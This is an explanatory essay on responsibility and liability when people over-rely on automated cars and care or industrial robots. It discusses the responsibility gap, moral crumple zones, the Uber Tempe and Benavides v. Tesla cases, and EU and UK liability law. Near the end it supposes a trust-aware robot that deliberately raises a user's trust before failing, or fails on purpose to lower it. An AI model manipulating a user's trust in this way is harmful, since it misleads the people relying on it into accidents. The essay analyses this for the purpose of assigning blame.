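A higher trust rating is not evidence that a robot has become safer. A useful trial would compare the same robot with the trust-aware function, without it, and with a simple rule instead, such as always asking for help with hard tasks. The third condition is needed because a simple rule might account for much of the benefit in the experiments with water bottles and groceries.

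The robot also has to fail during the trial, which it never did in the table-clearing experiments. Researchers should count how often people stop the robot when it is about to fail and how often they stop it needlessly. In some sessions, the software should overestimate the robot's abilities, so that researchers can see whether the function then leads people into accidents. The participants should resemble the intended users, which for a care robot means older people, some of them with memory loss, and their caregivers.

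Such a trial would have to be very large to study rare failures. If people wrongly rely on the robot in 1% of tasks and the function halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they stage a harmless failure that 40% of people would normally miss, and the function halves that share, about 80 people per version would be enough. A laboratory could run this trial with 240 people to test whether the function works for the staged failure, but researchers would need records from real use to find out whether it prevents the rare ones.

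Those records would need to include the robot's estimate of the person's trust, what the robot did as a result, how well it was performing the task, and what the person did next. The NTSB similarly wants cars to record what their automation was doing before a crash. The robot's records should cover near misses as well as injuries. They also need the total hours of use, because ten injuries in a thousand hours is a much higher rate than ten in a million. A software update can change both the robot's abilities and its estimates, so each report should state the software version.

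The Machinery Regulation will supply part of this by requiring machines that learn and act with some autonomy to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. But authorities may use the data only to check whether the machine complies with the rules, so it will not produce public accident rates. A year is also short for harms that build up slowly, such as a resident's growing isolation with a companion robot. The AI Act adds duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, though neither would necessarily capture near misses. The Commission must carry these duties over into the machinery rules by August 2028.

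Without a record of the robot's estimate of the user's trust, investigators could misread an accident. Suppose a lifting robot skips its usual reminder to check the sling because it judges that the aide is already wary of the robot. The aide is tired and forgets to check, and a resident slips. A log of the robot's movements would show that the robot worked normally and that the aide did not check the sling.

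## Who is responsible when reliance on a robot ends in harm

If a lifting robot fails to remind a tired aide to check the sling, the aide forgets, and a resident falls, both the robot and the aide helped cause the fall. Causal responsibility means only that the harm would not have happened without what the person or robot did or failed to do. Moral responsibility means that someone deserves blame, which usually requires that they could have known of the danger and done something about it. Legal responsibility determines whom a court can punish or order to pay, and it sometimes falls on people who did nothing wrong.

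Blame and legal liability can fall on different parties in the same accident. An aide may deserve little blame if the care home had her working a double shift, and the robot's manufacturer may have to pay even if its engineers were careful. Two people who could each have prevented a death may both be fully to blame for it, but a court that divides the damages between them has to make the shares add up to 100%.

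### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that behaves as its manual describes, but not for one whose brakes fail when she presses the pedal, because she has lost control of it.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
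2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, following rules that nobody wrote.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore can't predict everything it will do, even in principle.
4. So neither of them is responsible for the harm that results.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.
6. Society will not realistically give up such machines.
7. Some harms will therefore have nobody responsible for them.

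One objection is that the opening premise is too strict. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite because he could foresee that it might bite someone. A company that sells a robot it can't fully predict has likewise chosen to take a risk. A defender of Matthias can reply that this makes the company responsible for taking the risk, not for the particular injury. If the risk was small and the benefit large, taking it may have been right. In that case nobody deserves blame, although somebody may still owe the victim compensation, an explanation and a safer robot.

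Another objection is that few of the machines in actual accidents fit Matthias's description. Ford's engineers had deliberately limited how the cars in the two BlueCruise crashes responded to stationary vehicles. The dozers at Wilpinjong followed their program. In San Antonio, experience seems to have changed the driver, who had grown used to looking away, rather than the car. Trust-aware robots come closer to Matthias's case because they adapt to each person, but their designers still decide what a robot may do with its estimate of a person's trust.

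A weaker version of the argument survives both objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as saying that the less people can "directly control or intervene" in what a technology does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Responsibility is then a matter of degree, which suggests looking for the people who had the most control.

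### The moral crumple zone

The public often looks first at the person nearest the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC's introduction to Elish's work explains that in a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009.

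On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber employed a safety driver, who sat behind the wheel to watch and take over if necessary. She had been looking down for about a third of the trip, with a television programme streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her distraction was the probable cause.

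But the NTSB also described Uber's role. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When it identified an emergency, it waited one second, a delay that engineers had added to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and it rarely checked whether the remaining person was watching the road.

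Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator deserved some blame, because she had a brake pedal, a clear task and probably enough time. She had too much control to be a "moral crumple zone" in the sense of someone with none. The term better describes how the authorities divided the blame, since an operator can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. Uber made most of the decisions that left one bored employee as the only protection against a known weakness, but she was the only one convicted of a crime.

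In a 2018 article on attributing agency to automated systems, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that a self-driving car does act, but under people's supervision and authority, so we should think of the car and those people as a team. The people set the goals, can stop the robot and can change how it works. They usually remain responsible for what the team does, which leaves much less room for a gap in responsibility.

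The human in charge of the team can be someone other than the driver, however. On Nyholm's view, the driver is responsible when she supervises the car and can overrule it, and the company is responsible when it monitors its fleet and rewrites the software. In Tempe, that would make both responsible. But a person who lacks the information, time, authority or means to stop a robot safely is not really in charge, and holding her responsible would make her a crumple zone.

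### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people tend to be lenient towards the machine. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human driver and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, people blamed the machine less than the driver. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that governments set safety standards instead of leaving this to the courts. Beckers and colleagues found in 2022 that people blamed drivers of partially automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

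The features that raise trust can also change who gets blamed. In a 2014 study, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a self-driving car, and some rode in the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless car and blamed Iris less after a crash that was clearly another driver's fault. A manufacturer may therefore benefit from giving its robot a friendly voice, because customers rely on the robot more and complain less when relying on it ends in harm.

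These experiments used imaginary or simulated crashes, and no participant had to decide whether a bereaved family should receive compensation. A real jury also hears weeks of evidence about how a company designed its product.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a death between a distracted driver and the company that made his car. Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, was steering his 2019 Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling on which claims the jury should hear.

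The driver, George McGee, had pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph on a road where Autopilot would not exceed 45. The car displayed a message that it would not brake while he pressed the pedal. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not brake or sound an alert. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee agreed that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

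Asking whether McGee knew he was responsible is not enough, because he understood his duties but misjudged what the car could do. He testified that he understood the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs, and that watching the road was his job. But he also said that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car. The judge compared him to a ship's captain who knows he answers for the voyage but thinks his first mate can handle the ship.

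In three months of owning his Tesla, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued driving with Autopilot on. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla logged this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot or give him more training.

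The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims, so he was not a defendant. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

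A driver who sued over his own injuries would probably have done much worse than Benavides and Angulo, who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that, in most American states, someone who bears most of the fault for an accident collects nothing. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to the school's earlier article, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

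### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court above Judge Bloom's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone was to blame. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and its allies add that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say ordinary buyers did not then expect a car to watch them with a camera, refuse to run Autopilot on unsuitable roads, or brake for objects outside its lane. They also argue that braking for such objects would have caused false alarms, and that a manufacturer has no duty to warn people of obvious dangers, such as driving without looking.

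The plaintiffs had answered most of this before the trial, arguing that the law requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable carelessness and that a death can have more than one cause. Cadillac's rival system already would not run on roads it was not designed for, and the NTSB had urged car makers to add such limits in 2017. Judge Bloom agreed with the plaintiffs about the warnings. She wrote that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, not driving while distracted. A jury could find that this danger was not obvious, given the product's name and what Tesla had said about it.

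Causation is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and that drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. No one can know what would have happened that evening without Autopilot, but the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause. McGee's testimony that he expected the car to stop is fairly good evidence of that, although he gave it after the crash and had a reason to share the blame.

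The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida allows them against a car maker only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another group supporting Tesla, argues that a company that followed industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and bore less than half the fault can't have shown such disregard. A Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a similar case a few months before the trial. Judge Bloom replied that her case had a fuller record, from which a jury could find that Tesla had ignored warnings it could have acted on.

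The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. If the court won't reverse the verdict, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The foundation wants them to be no higher than the compensation.

| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
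|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Limit of three times the compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Limit equal to the compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Verdict reversed | None | None | Nothing |

A ruling would matter beyond this case because so few others reach a jury. In mid-2026, Tesla settled a suit over the death of Johna Story, 71, who was hit by a Tesla while directing traffic around an earlier crash in Arizona. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to the company's automation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). In September, Tesla settled another suit, over a driver who died when his car hit a parked fire engine in California,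 according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms of both settlements are secret. Settlements compensate families sooner, but they leave other drivers and manufacturers with little idea of when the law would hold them liable.

### Katy, Texas, and the value of a log

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police the car had been driving itself. Avila's family sued him and Tesla within a week (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

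The car's data contradicted that account. The driver was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which, like Autopilot, requires a driver to watch the road. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Covering Katy reported that prosecutors had charged him with manslaughter two weeks before the NTSB report came out. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

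Without the log, the crash would have looked like a failure of automation, and a jury might have had only the driver's account. But the log records how far the pedal went down, not why. The driver said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, and an unconscious man's foot can rest on a pedal. Investigators need other evidence, such as medical records or a camera image of his face, to determine whether he was unconscious.

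McGee had also pressed the accelerator, so the two crashes differ mostly in their details. He pressed it no more than 20% of the way, and Autopilot kept steering. A headline that the driver "overrode the system" would have been partly true of both crashes. Without precise records, no one can tell whether a driver had taken over or had added some speed and still expected help.

The company that holds the crash data has an interest in what they show. Tesla published its account of the Katy data four days after the crash. Electrek reports that in the Benavides case Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and that the judge penalised the company after an independent researcher recovered the data. A log protects people fairly only if the injured side can get it as quickly as the manufacturer.

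### Who pays in Europe and Britain

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses that problem. It replaces a law from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so for years the old rules will still apply to most robots now in use. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until the national law is in place.

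Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer is also responsible for later updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer.

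Injured people still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right, although the company can still try to disprove it.

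Under the directive, the Key Largo victims could have claimed the full compensation of about $129 million from Tesla, rather than only Tesla's 33% share. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as the driver, was also at fault. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of the money from McGee. The directive would not have entitled the victims to the $200 million in punitive damages. If McGee had been injured, he could have received less compensation, or none, because of his own carelessness.

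Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives. A government-approved company is responsible instead, and it commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information. The person must still take over when the car gives proper notice. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

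Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, the insurer first compensates the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A family does not have to prove what was wrong with the software before it is paid. But a person who carelessly lets the car drive itself in unsuitable conditions can't claim for her own injuries if that carelessness was the sole cause of the crash, so users still have some responsibility for judging when to rely on the car.

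These protections don't cover someone using BlueCruise or Autopilot, because a car that needs constant supervision doesn't count as self-driving. The driver remains liable for how the car drives. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself.

### A care robot and a contractor's robot

Suppose a robot that reached the market after the EU's new product liability rules took effect lowers a resident of a European nursing home too fast and breaks her hip. She can claim compensation from the manufacturer. The court must consider the people the robot was meant for, so her brittle bones do not excuse the manufacturer, even if its engineers tested the robot on healthy adults. If the aide also attached the sling badly, the manufacturer still owes the resident full compensation.

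The resident may have a separate claim against the care home if it failed to train the aide or ignored earlier faults in the robot. That claim depends on national law and usually requires proof that the home was careless. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. The home bears more of the blame if it refused to install a safety update, because the manufacturer isn't liable for harm that results from the owner's refusal.

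A hazardous site usually involves more parties. Suppose a chemical company hires a contractor, whose robot reports that a pump room is clear. The operator passes this on, and one of the chemical company's workers enters and breathes toxic gas. If the robot's sensor was faulty, the worker can claim from its manufacturer. If the sensor worked as its manual described but could not detect that gas, the manufacturer is probably not liable, provided it made this limit clear. The contractor may then be at fault for sending the wrong robot, and the chemical company for not telling the contractor which gas was in the pipes.

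The worker's employer will often pay first, through compulsory accident insurance, and many countries restrict further claims against the employer. The companies then dispute who pays the rest under their contracts. Ideally, they have agreed in those contracts who checks the robot's report before anyone relies on it. A contractor that substantially modifies the robot, for example by retraining its hazard detector, can also count as its manufacturer under the directive and take on the same liability. The directive does not cover damage to the plant's equipment, because it excludes property used only for work.

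### If the machine had measured the overtrust

No court appears to have decided a case about a robot that estimated trust. The case involving McGee's strikeouts comes closest, because they recorded inattention, which is often a result of overtrust. If his car had instead estimated that he trusted it too much and then done nothing, whether Tesla was more responsible would depend on what the company knew, could control and could foresee.

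A single estimate is poor evidence of overtrust. At 81% accuracy, and with one driver in ten overtrusting the car as assumed earlier, only about a third of flagged drivers overtrust it. If the estimator flags the same driver on three separate trips and its errors are unrelated, the chance that he overtrusts the car rises to 90%. Errors about the same person are probably related, so the true figure is probably lower, but a long run of flags is still hard to dismiss, and 23 strikeouts in three months are even harder to dismiss.

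The manufacturer's employees decided what the software would do whenever the number was high, even if they decided it should do nothing, and they could foresee that the number would be high for some drivers. The manufacturer might object that the number was stored in the car's memory and no employee ever saw it. That is a fair point about blame in this particular driver's case, but the employees are still responsible for what they decided the software would do.

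The manufacturer also has control, at least in a case like McGee's. One of the plaintiffs' experts said Tesla could have disabled automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts. Another thought that a remedy in Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have led to McGee's suspension before the crash. The case against a manufacturer is weaker if it has no safe response. For instance, if the estimate rises only seconds before a crash, switching off the steering could make things worse.

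A maker that measures overtrust and ignores it bears more responsibility for the harm that follows, though the user's responsibility need not shrink as a result. The same applies to an employer that receives estimates of overtrust. If a site manager's screen shows for a month that a technician never checks his robot's reports, the manager can't treat a resulting accident as a surprise.

Companies seem to have a reason not to measure trust, because a car without an estimator leaves no log that could be used against its maker. But not measuring trust protects a company only if the danger was hard to foresee, and by 2019 car makers had received official warnings about inattentive drivers for two years. Judge Bloom allowed the punitive claim largely because of such warnings and Tesla's public statements, which would have existed without any record of McGee's strikeouts. Courts can remove the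 remaining incentive by asking what a careful company would have measured, as well as what the company did measure.

### If the machine had raised the trust

A robot that raises someone's trust before it fails has contributed to the harm. The table-clearing robot's software is built on the assumption that it never drops a glass, when it usually does. Its early successes with bottles make a broken glass about six times as likely, so about five in six of the breakages would not have happened if the robot had not built trust first. That is well above the "more likely than not" standard that many courts use for causation.

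With an ordinary product, it is hard to prove that the manufacturer's efforts to raise trust led someone to rely on it. Tesla had aired a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, but nobody could show that McGee had seen it, and he said that Elon Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase. A trust-aware robot would make the connection much easier to prove because it would record what it did to raise trust and how the person responded. The same log could also help the manufacturer. If it showed that the user had doubted the robot all along but used it anyway, the company could argue that he knowingly took the risk.

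How much blame the maker deserves depends on what it knew. A company that knew the robot dropped glasses and still programmed it to gain people's trust has done something close to fraud. The company deserves less blame if it believed its own wrong figure, though it should have tested the robot with glasses before encouraging anyone to trust it with them. Either way, under the European directive, the company would have to pay if a dropped glass injured someone and the court found the robot defective. A robot that fails on purpose to lower a person's trust creates a similar problem if that person takes over needlessly and gets hurt.

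Product defect law already links a maker's liability to the trust the maker creates. Under one of Florida's two tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A company that persuades its customers to expect more therefore raises the standard its product has to meet. But because the test concerns ordinary consumers, a court would have to decide whether to count an expectation that a robot created in only one person by studying and influencing her.

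### The user who was warned

The best argument for the manufacturer is that the user knew the risk and relied on the machine anyway. Each time McGee switched on automatic steering, he saw a message telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual included a warning that the car might not brake for stationary vehicles when travelling above 50 mph. He had also worked out how to get around the lockouts. Adults are entitled to take risks, and if companies had to pay for every choice their customers made against advice, they might withdraw products that help careful people.

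This is a good reason to hold the user responsible, though not solely responsible, since Benavides and Angulo received no warning and made no choice. The jury gave McGee twice Tesla's share of the responsibility. A warning also has to address the mistake the person is making. McGee already knew that his job was to keep his hands on the wheel, and the warning to do so did not correct his belief that the car would stop for a parked car. If a robot gives a warning while doing other things to win the user's trust, its maker can't fairly rely on the warning alone.

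The argument that the user was warned is strongest when the warning is specific and timely, the user has a reasonable alternative, and the machine has done nothing to make the user ignore the warning. All of these conditions hold for a technician who reads "gas sensor not working" and then sends a colleague into the room, so most of the blame is his. Almost none hold for a woman with dementia who leans on a robot that can't support her weight. She may not remember the warning or have anyone else to lean on, and her family or care home probably made the decision to rely on the robot.
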